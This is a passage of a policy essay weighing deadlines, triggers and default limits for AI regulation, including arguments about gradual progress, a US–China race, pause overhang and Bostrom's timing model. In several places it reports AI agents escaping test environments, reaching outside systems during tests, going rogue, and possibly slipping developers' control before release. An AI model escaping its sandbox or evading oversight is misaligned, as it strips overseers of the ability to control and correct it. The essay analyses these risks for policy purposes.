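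It is harder to check whether a deadline has been met if nobody has defined what is due. The organisers deliberately endorsed no particular red lines and left the wording to negotiators, which probably helped them attract signatures. It also means that a government interpreting the deadline generously could point to the Paris declaration and say that it had made a start.

Deadlines written into law make legislators decide, but the decision may not be the one the deadline's supporters wanted. The EU, for example, amended its high-risk AI rules just before they were due to apply, but only to postpone them. A deadline in an open letter is weaker, because nothing happens to a government that ignores it.

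A deadline can be useful even if its date is arbitrary, as voting ages are. The length of the six-month pause proposed in 2023 was arbitrary, and Anthropic's eighteen-month deadline was partly so. But when a legislature knows it should act within two or three years, the benefit of setting a specific month outweighs the harm of choosing the wrong one.

The damage to credibility is harder to judge. Semafor said the long series of appeals resembled experts "screaming into the void". Yet the Future of Life Institute's next big appeal, a 2025 statement against superintelligence, has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. That shows the missed date did not put off supporters, but it doesn't measure the opinion of the people who matter, legislators who were doubtful to begin with.

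Another worry is that a deadline would produce a rushed law. Anthropic argued the opposite in 2024, that delay would lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation". New Zealand's gun ban shows how fast a parliament can move after a disaster, though that parliament already knew what to ban. If legislators are going to hurry at some point, they will probably write a better AI law before an accident than in the month after one.

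### Triggers

A trigger avoids the need to guess when the danger will come. Under Anthropic's safety policy, for example, the company tests its models and has to add safeguards once a model reaches a defined level of capability. Similarly, OpenAI's rules say it would halt development of a model with critical hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. People with very different forecasts can agree on a trigger, because even a sceptic who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away gives up almost nothing by accepting a limit that starts when superintelligence gets close.

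They do have to agree on what to measure. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then using test cases to shrink the grey area between them. This is feasible for a model copying itself, which is an identifiable act, but much harder for "power-seeking", because a model that requests more computing power may just need it for its assigned task.

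Whether an incident sets off a trigger can depend on how the trigger is defined. Türk told the Human Rights Council that "AI that escapes its testing environment" is "too powerful". The Hugging Face attack would have set off a trigger defined that way, yet SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it.

Triggers can also come too late. To be useful, a trigger has to go off early enough to leave time for two things:

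warning needed = time to notice + time to respond

Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January break-in, and California took twelve to pass SB 53, for a total of about nineteen months. If the dangerous level had been the 49% that models reached on SWE-bench in October 2024, a trigger nineteen months earlier would have had to go off in March 2023, before Anthropic's Claude 2 solved even one problem in fifty. Few legislators would have believed then that the danger was near.

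Passing the law beforehand, so that the trigger only has to activate it, would cut the response time to days and the total delay to about seven months. Aguirre proposed a version of this in The Hill's *Six months later, our call to slow AI development is more crucial*, arguing that the American government should "at minimum" be able to trigger a pause. Even then, the threshold has to move if progress speeds up, because models that improve twice as fast will advance twice as far in the seven months before anyone notices.

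With a trigger, somebody has to declare that a model has reached the threshold. A company that would then have to stop work has a reason to interpret its own test results as showing that the model is still below it. Even an honest evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, as METR was with Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

The effect of a red line therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. The IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of dialogues between leading AI scientists, puts the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the lines. The OECD essay says that "probably they cannot" do this for today's language models, because nobody understands the models' internal workings well enough. A red line could then amount to an immediate ban on many current systems, whereas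 if the burden falls on regulators, they may never have enough evidence to act.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, the economy depends on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission that studied the motor car in its early years and thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

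Deadlines and triggers carry different risks under this dilemma. Governments that act by an early date keep more control but have to guess at the harm, and may regulate against one that never appears. Those that wait for a trigger learn more but risk finding the technology too entrenched to restrain. Some of that entrenchment is permanent for AI, since published model weights cannot be recalled.

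There may be a period when people know enough about a technology to regulate it and it is not yet too entrenched to change, though the dilemma doesn't guarantee one. The summer of 2026 is reasonable evidence that this period has begun for AI, because officials now have detailed records of models breaking out of tests and most of the hardware is still in a few large data centres.

To keep technology controllable, Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to reverse and whose mistakes show up quickly. On that advice, a temporary limit on training is better than a permanent one, and delaying the release of a model's weights is better than releasing them right away. But even a temporary limit has drawbacks, and a competitor may gain a lead that can't be reversed.

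### A limit by default

Legislators can combine a fixed date with a trigger by setting a limit that takes effect on that date unless developers have met certain conditions. The US Congress did this with toxic waste in 1984. It banned the burial of untreated hazardous waste in stages, on dates up to May 1990, unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by then. Lawyers call such a provision a hammer. Industry usually gains when a regulator is slow, but the threat of a ban gave it a strong reason to want the standards finished. The agency issued the last set in May 1990.

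The conditional ban in the 2025 superintelligence statement is an extreme version with no date. A less drastic law might forbid companies to train models above a set level after 1 January 2029 unless independent evaluators had confirmed that people could monitor those models and shut them down. If a model escaped from a test in a serious incident, the limit would take effect earlier. The table compares this law with a fixed limit on the same date and with a trigger alone, assuming that legislators have passed each law in advance.

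| What happens | Fixed limit in 2029 | Trigger alone | Default limit with an early trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger comes before 2029 and tests reveal it early | Too late | In time | In time |
| Danger comes before 2029 and tests miss it | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Danger comes after 2029 and tests miss it | In time | Too late | In time, unless evaluators wrongly approve the model |
| Danger never comes | Lost benefits for as long as the limit lasts | Little cost, barring false alarms | Little cost if developers can meet the conditions |

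Combining a fixed date with triggers works best where tests are unreliable, because a lack of evidence then leaves the limit in place instead of preventing it from being imposed. The combination does nothing about a danger that arrives before the date and goes unnoticed. Only an earlier date would help with that, and it would sacrifice more if the danger is far off.

The conditions are the hardest part to write. If no developer can meet them, the default becomes an indefinite ban, which some supporters would welcome but many legislators would not knowingly vote for. If they are too easy to meet, the date will have little effect. Legislators can also postpone the date, as the EU did. They could make postponement harder by allowing only short extensions, each requiring a separate public vote, but a later legislature could repeal that rule.

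## The objection that progress will be gradual

Many people who oppose a deadline agree that AI will change a great deal. They expect the change to be gradual enough for governments to deal with problems as they appear. "Gradual" can mean three different things here, and each has different consequences for a deadline:

- AI's capabilities will improve slowly. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, takes this view of superintelligence. If he is right, governments can wait, and a limit in the next few years would restrain something that isn't coming.
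- Capabilities will improve fast but spread slowly through society. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of this view. It favours rules on how hospitals, banks or police forces use AI, each on its own timetable, over a date for limiting development.
- Progress will be fast but continuous, so people will get warnings in time to respond. AI companies' safety policies rely on this when they add safeguards only after tests show that a model has reached a certain level. It favours a trigger over a date, as long as legislators pass the law beforehand.

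People often defend one of these claims with evidence for another. For example, slow adoption in hospitals is not evidence that the models are improving slowly.

### Huang and Hinton

On the podcast No Priors, Huang said he saw no researchers with "any reasonable ability to create god AI", according to *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* in Tom's Hardware. He said it might arrive someday, but on a biblical or galactic timescale.

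In an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times in September 2026, Huang said of Geoffrey Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Huang also called Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% risk of human extinction from AI within decades "not grounded on science".

Hinton replied in The Guardian on 13 October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that people would not board a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. He added that AI agents going rogue and communicating among themselves had sounded like science fiction only a few years earlier, and that "it's all happened".

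Hinton got one famous prediction wrong. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. The journalist Thompson notes that radiologists' employment and wages are still rising. But Hinton's mistake was mostly about how quickly a hospital can replace a person, so it is better evidence that AI spreads slowly than that it improves slowly.

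Huang is right that nobody can derive 10% from data, because there are no past superintelligences to count. But an estimate of 0.1% would have the same problem, so the lack of data is no reason to assume that the risk is small. The bus comparison also understates what a society may lose by giving up advanced AI, since a passenger who skips one bus can take the next and lose little.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress lately. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The claim that improvement will be slow is now the hardest of the three to defend, although one fast year does not show that superintelligence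 is near.

### AI as normal technology

The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) does not depend on AI improving slowly. The paper counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how people should treat it. They reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species", a habit they see in both optimists and pessimists.

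Their prediction depends on separating stages that people tend to treat as one. Narayanan gives programming as an example in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers develop a language model, a company turns it into a code editor, and some people start making simple apps with it. Eventually people might reorganise their habits around software made for one person. A new model directly speeds up only the first stage.

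The later stages are slow for reasons that a better model doesn't remove. AI tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis have often failed when hospitals used them. Self-driving cars took much longer than their makers expected because roads produce so many unusual situations. The two authors therefore expect AI to need decades to transform most fields, Prospect reports. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had also redesigned their buildings and working methods, which took about forty years.

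They place most of the risk in deployment because the same ability can be harmless or harmful depending on where someone uses it. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request usually doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. An email provider can see that the message went to thousands of strangers with a suspicious link, so the provider is better placed to stop it. They argue similarly that an AI pursuing its own goals could do great harm only if people gave it power, and that people would normally test it on less important work first. They also think ordinary engineering, such as restricted permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, can limit what a capable system does.

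This is why they prefer resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and repair harm, to limits on who may develop AI. They think such limits would be hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread. They also think limits would leave a few companies in charge of the technology, so that a single flaw or abuse of power could affect everyone. Fixing vulnerable software helps against both human and AI attackers. They also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which would be useful whichever forecast is right. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they compare their view with the *AI 2027* scenario and announce a book for 2027.

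Narayanan has since applied the argument to Anthropic's finding that Claude led about 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. He replied that automating tasks is not the same as automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He expects AI to take over any work that someone can specify clearly, leaving people with the essential tasks in between that are hard to specify. If so, even automating all of the clearly specified work would not cause a sudden break.

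He also warned of a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists produce more while science as a whole advances more slowly. AI could make this worse, because researchers who consult the same few models may end up with the same ideas. He thinks it is probably too early to tell whether this will affect the AI companies.

### More code without much more progress

The best support for Narayanan's position comes from Google DeepMind. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning that AI was automating some parts of research but had not sped it up much overall. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt. Argon scored above the trend, which Google put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

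The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), citing the same document, reports that AI was meanwhile writing more than 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, though about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. If writing code had been the main constraint on Google's progress, a change that large should have sped it up noticeably.

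On 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains and faster releases. Argon was one of four Gemini 4 models that Google had launched in five weeks, so his explanation for that model differs from the safety report's. Some of the conflict comes from the term "recursive self-improvement". Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not say the loop runs by itself. AI could also be doing a large share of the work without raising the overall pace, if each improvement is getting harder to find, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

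The safety report deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend, though Google chose the measure. A company has some reason to understate acceleration in a document about risk and overstate it in a newspaper interview. Google's trend may also not hold for its competitors. A DeepMind employee told Axios that Google did not prioritise coding agents while it was defending its search business against ChatGPT (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026).

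Outside the AI companies, the gap between effort and results is even wider. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. People still had to decide what was worth building, test it and find users.

Adoption is also slow. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In an earlier interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan noted that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, less than 1% of free ChatGPT users and less than 7% of paying ones used its reasoning models on a given day. But such a lag can shrink quickly. Days after OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, its chief executive reported that use had risen to 7% of free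 users and 24% of paying ones.

These findings are good evidence about the economy but weaker evidence about AI research. An AI company can use a better training method as soon as it works, without finding a customer for it, and can see fairly quickly whether the method improved its model.

### Chips, experiments and the limits of self-improvement

AI research could still have bottlenecks of its own. If coding makes up a fraction f of a research project and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by:

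speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose coding is half the work on a project. Doing it ten times as fast makes the whole project about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding only doubles the project's speed. Thomas Kwa of METR makes the same point about Anthropic's code. According to a discussion of Kwa's analysis, this limit holds if researchers can't do without the other half of their work.

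AI could take over the other half as well, but the company would then run short of chips to test all the AI's ideas. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a paper on whether AI could still improve itself explosively with a fixed amount of computing power. The paper covers two obstacles: the chips limit how many experiments a company can run at once, and training each new generation of models can take months.

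A simple model shows why the first obstacle matters so much. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. Let a measure how much of each gain in efficiency turns into more useful research: a is 1 if twice the efficiency means twice the research, and 0 if it means no extra research at all. The time that one doubling of efficiency takes, compared with the doubling before it, is then:

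time ratio = 2^(1/r − a)

If the ratio is below 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last and progress keeps accelerating. If it is above 1, progress slows down. The table assumes, for illustration, that r is 2 and that the first doubling takes six months, since nobody has measured a or r well enough to settle the question.

| Extra research when AI becomes twice as efficient | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
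|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (a = 1, no shortage of chips) | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |
| 41% (a = 0.5) | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 19% (a = 0.25, severe shortage) | 6 months | 7.1 months | 8.5 months | 10.1 months |

A shortage of chips can turn accelerating progress into steady or slowing progress, even when AI does all the research. Forethought thinks companies might find ways around the shortage. In the past, better methods have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could test more and more ideas. But some methods show their full benefit only in very large runs, as researchers saw when they compared the Transformer with older designs, and smaller runs cannot always replace those.

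Companies are also buying more chips. Google's parent, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. That finding counts against the gradual view, but outsiders cannot examine it properly because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

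All three rows of the table begin with the same six months, so one observed doubling in pace fits any of them. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Experts looking at the same facts disagree about whether it will. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automated AI research, describes some observers who expect full automation and rapid acceleration, and others who see only an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

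### Losing control before release

Slow adoption protects people only from dangers that arise from adoption. Christiano fears that a company could lose control of a system while still developing it, before any hospital or bank has bought it. In his interview with Patel, he explained why even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people could not compete with or control.

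AI companies adopt AI faster than anyone else. The share of Google's code changes that were heavily AI-assisted rose from 44% to 91% in five months. The forecaster Peter Wildeford points out, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that companies also have unreleased models that are stronger than the public ones, and run them with far more computing power than customers do. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, such as safety approvals and years of retraining staff, mostly don't apply inside these companies.

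The summer's break-ins offer some support to both sides. Agents reached outside systems during tests, before anyone running those systems had chosen to use them, so a model can affect the world without passing through the usual stages of adoption. But cutting the tests off from the internet, which would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, is the kind of ordinary precaution Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They can also reasonably ask how a model would get from a company's servers to decisive power while many people and institutions were trying to stop it.

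Narayanan accepts part of the objection. He told O'Reilly that recursive self-improvement (RSI) would be no exception to the slow patterns he sees in other technologies. But in his reply to Anthropic's figures, he wrote that human control could break down under "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI improves AI without people. He thinks people don't have to check every task but do need enough points in the process where they can step in. He considers the closed loop a more important and more practical target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence.

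The two statements are compatible, since the effects of a self-improving AI could spread slowly even if its developers had lost control of it. Together they put Narayanan closer to supporters of a deadline than the word "normal" suggests. A rule that kept people involved in AI research would be a binding limit on development, and it would need lead time like any other law. One forecaster, extrapolating from Anthropic's data, projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will be close to fully automated by the end of that year. If that is right, legislators would have to start now on a law that took a year to pass. The projection may well be wrong, because the last and hardest parts of a job often take longest to automate. But a legislator who shares Narayanan's outlook still needs an estimate of when AI might be able to improve itself without people.

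### Warnings that people may not recognise

Continuous progress can still be fast, and it has no obvious point at which everyone agrees that the warning has come. Christiano argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, that AI would probably transform the economy through a fairly smooth acceleration, not a sudden jump. He now thinks that a takeover within a year is a serious possibility.

Anthropic's safety policy, for example, defines dramatic acceleration as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, where automation by AI is a plausible cause. In a report published in August, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read a private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be above two. Anthropic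 thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

METR published its findings about three months after Anthropic's August report. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company told investors only that it "may imminently" do so. They can honestly disagree because 1.97 and 2 are practically the same. A law that took effect at 2 would still treat them differently, and the company would have good grounds to dispute the measurement.

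Companies have also relied on weak evidence to judge how close they are. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. People are poor judges of their own speed. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but a company still can't reliably measure acceleration by asking its staff.

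### What to watch in 2027

Both sides expect AI to do more of the research over the next year. They disagree about how this will affect the pace of progress, so the next year could provide much better evidence than the last one.

| Measurement by late 2027 | Result that would favour gradual change | Result that would favour an early deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Pace at Anthropic as Claude leads more of the research | Stays near twice the old rate, or falls, although Claude leads most of the work | Reaches three or four times the old rate and is still rising |
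| Research tasks that AI does with full autonomy | Stay near zero | Become a substantial share, including decisions about what to study |
| Google's capability index | Keeps its steady trend | Bends upwards by more than extra chips can explain |
| Useful research from a fixed number of chips | Rises little as companies add AI researchers | Rises almost in step with AI's efficiency |
| Time from crossing a danger threshold to outside confirmation | Weeks | Many months |

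The pace at Anthropic would be the most informative of these. If Claude led 80% of the research there and progress was no faster than in 2026, that would be strong evidence for Narayanan's argument about human bottlenecks. If the pace doubled again, people would have much less reason to call the first doubling a one-off, though a second doubling would not by itself show that the systems were dangerous.

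If business adoption rose from 25% to 35%, or sales slowed, legislators would learn little about what happens inside a laboratory before an AI system is released. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. That is a good question about how fast AI spreads, but it doesn't address what happens before release.

However, the public cannot see most of these measurements. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress has not changed pace, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted evidence.

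## The objection that a slowdown would backfire

Some opponents of a deadline agree that AI could soon be dangerous but object that slowing down would make matters worse. A rival could take the lead, or chips and ideas could pile up and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. People would die waiting for better medicine, and control over AI could end up in very few hands.

### Rivals that keep going

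Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the rivalry argument in 2024. He wanted the United States to compete hard with China because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that a country well ahead could give up part of its lead to work on safety, and could negotiate international rules from a position of strength. In response to the 2025 statement against superintelligence, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026).

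Companies have the same fear about one another, but a national law can stop every company in a country at once. No such law can cover both the United States and China, so each country has to guess what the other will do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, includes a worked example of that choice. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

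| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan sets the value of survival at 1 and of strategic control at 4. The two countries share control equally unless only one of them races, in which case that country gets all of it. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both countries pause, each gets a payoff of 90% × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, while a country that races alone gets 80% × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

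Racing is A's best choice whatever B does. If B slows down, A gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by slowing down too. If B races, A gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by slowing down. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1.0, although both would have preferred the 2.5 they would get if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is what people have in mind when they say nobody can risk stopping first.

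The result depends on the numbers, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is the same whether one country races or both do, and everything else stays as it was. The best choices then change as that risk rises:

| Risk of catastrophe if anyone races | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Below 34% | Race | Race |
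| 34% to 70% | Pause | Race |
| Above 70% | Pause | Pause |

Between 34% and 70%, mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by abandoning it alone. A mutual race is stable too, so the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, calls this a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. Two governments that both believed Christiano's coin-flip estimate would be in this range. Governments that valued control no more than survival would do best to pause in every case, even at Gan's original risks.

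Restraint can also be stable at the original risks if cheaters are likely enough to be caught. Suppose a country caught cheating in time ends up in the ordinary race and gets 1.0. If the chance of being caught in time is 32%, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as keeping the agreement. That threshold is surprisingly low, though a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. Whether inspectors could reach even 32% depends on how well countries can verify compliance.

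In this kind of game, Aschenbrenner's healthy lead makes the leading country readier to pause but its rival readier to race. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and calculate how bad a catastrophe has to be, compared with the benefit of winning, before each side prefers to pause. If the countries are level and the winner takes everything, both prefer to pause once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If one country has a 95% chance of winning, it prefers to pause however mild the catastrophe, but its rival will join only if a catastrophe is about 3.9 times as bad as winning is good. Two of the paper's seven contributors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement against superintelligence, but anyone can check the formulas.

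### How close China is

America's lead has shrunk by some measures. Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June 2026, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures (ChinaTechNews.com, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. But in late November, Ahmed warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's output (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

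These estimates are consistent, since a gap of a few per cent on a benchmark can take months to close. The percentages are based on public models, and American companies have stronger unreleased models. China Daily is also a state newspaper with a reason to report good news. The gap in months matters more for planning a slowdown, but it is less certain.

The rivalry argument also assumes that China would race if it could. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They do not yet see as much secrecy, or such tight controls on technology, as in the nuclear arms race. They add that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the American technology industry, which benefits from policies meant to win a race. However, Roussel and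 colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Although this is one company's plan and not government policy, it shows that the ambition exists in China.

A country can also catch up without trying to win. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese developers. Those developers would keep working if the American companies stopped, whatever the Chinese government thought about superintelligence.

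How quickly followers caught up would depend on how much they learned from the leader. Gan uses an estimate by the AI Futures Project that a country six months behind would need about 12 months to draw level with a leader that had stopped. For both figures to be right, about 81% of the follower's initial progress has to come from the leader's ideas. The follower would have fewer of those ideas left to learn as the gap closed. On these figures, the United States could pause alone for almost a year and still be ahead, but not for three years. A follower that stole model weights or research secrets would catch up sooner.

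Gan also calculates that the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months and 27% if both do. The 80% comes from a deliberately grim scenario, so the differences between the figures matter more than their levels. They suggest that a short pause by the leader alone could reduce the risk nearly as much as a joint one. However, this assumes that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, even a two-year joint pause leaves the risk at 79%, because the follower still goes through its own dangerous period later.

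Rendall and colleagues also argue that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the American government uses its lead to work on safety and China does not attack before the United States reaches superintelligence. The first condition is in some doubt, since the Trump administration cites competition with China as a reason not to regulate.

### Progress stored up during a pause

If governments stop large training runs but factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods, the first run after the pause could be far more powerful than the last one before it. People call this stored-up capacity an overhang. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the risk from AI to a wide audience, lists an overhang among more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026).

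For an example, take Gan's assumption that computing power doubles every six months, which means it grows fourfold each year, and Epoch AI's central estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year. After a pause of t years:

stored-up growth = (4 × 10)ᵗ

After two years this is 1,600. The table shows how it changes if governments also limit chips or research.

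| What governments limit for two years | Growth in chips | Gain from better methods | Jump available at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 16 times | 100 times | 1,600 times |
| Training runs, and research runs at half its usual rate | 16 times | 10 times | 160 times |
| Training runs and chip production | None | 100 times | 100 times |
| Training runs and all research on better methods | 16 times | None | 16 times |
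| All three | None | None | None |

The 1,600-fold jump would be the same two years of growth arriving all at once, so it would leave AI no more advanced than it would have been without the pause. The table's figure for the gain from better methods is probably too high, because some of that gain comes from training frontier models, which the pause would have stopped. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow research on methods dramatically. A government worried about a jump would therefore have to limit research directly, and research is harder to police than a chip factory.

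People would also have less time to react after the pause. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Sixteen times as many chips make research four times as fast in this model. If development paused for two years at the start while chip production continued, the same progress would then take about six and a half months. If chip production stopped too, it would still take 18 months.

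Whether the faster stretch is more dangerous depends on how risk grows with speed. If AI advances three times as fast and the risk per month triples, the total risk is unchanged because the danger lasts a third as long. If the risk per month rises ninefold, the total triples. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that if monthly risk rises in proportion to speed, an early pause could lower the total risk even if researchers learned nothing during it, because AI would later spend less time at each dangerous level. A pause that began after month 12.8 of the scenario would be worthwhile only if it produced some safety knowledge. The assumption of proportional risk looks optimistic to me, since investigators and legislators can't work three times as fast just because AI is advancing three times as fast.

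In *Press Play To Continue*, the policy analyst Leicht criticises a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would stop data centre construction. Such a ban would at least limit the build-up of chips in the United States. But according to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, Leicht also expects that any pause likely to become law would be one-sided and lack export controls. Chip makers could then sell abroad the chips that American companies had no room for, which would strengthen the rivals that Aschenbrenner worries about. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that a pause is supposed to give people time to improve the situation. Leicht concedes that this is fair but doubts that the AI industry's finances would survive a pause intact.

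### Deaths and lost growth while people wait

Bostrom's main argument is that superintelligence might save people who would die during a delay. Some 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure ageing as well as disease. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

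(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The limit is so high because the assumed gain is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom presents the 97% as a result about life expectancy, not as a level of risk a government should accept.

A government can also wait while researchers make AI safer, so Bostrom goes on to calculate the best delay. Waiting makes sense for as long as:

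risk removed in a year > share of people who die in that year × chance that a launch would succeed

If the risk of catastrophe is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year removes 2 percentage points of risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. Multiplying that by the 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe gives a loss of 2 points as well, so the gain and the loss are nearly equal and the best delay is short. If the risk is 50%, a year of waiting removes 5 points and the loss is only 1.25. The table gives some of the best delays in the paper.

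| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom does not oppose all delay. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of ending in disaster and safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year, the best choice in his model is to wait more than nine years. Delay does more harm than good when the risk is small or when waiting does little to reduce it. The disagreement is therefore largely about how productive safety research would be during a slowdown, which nobody has measured.

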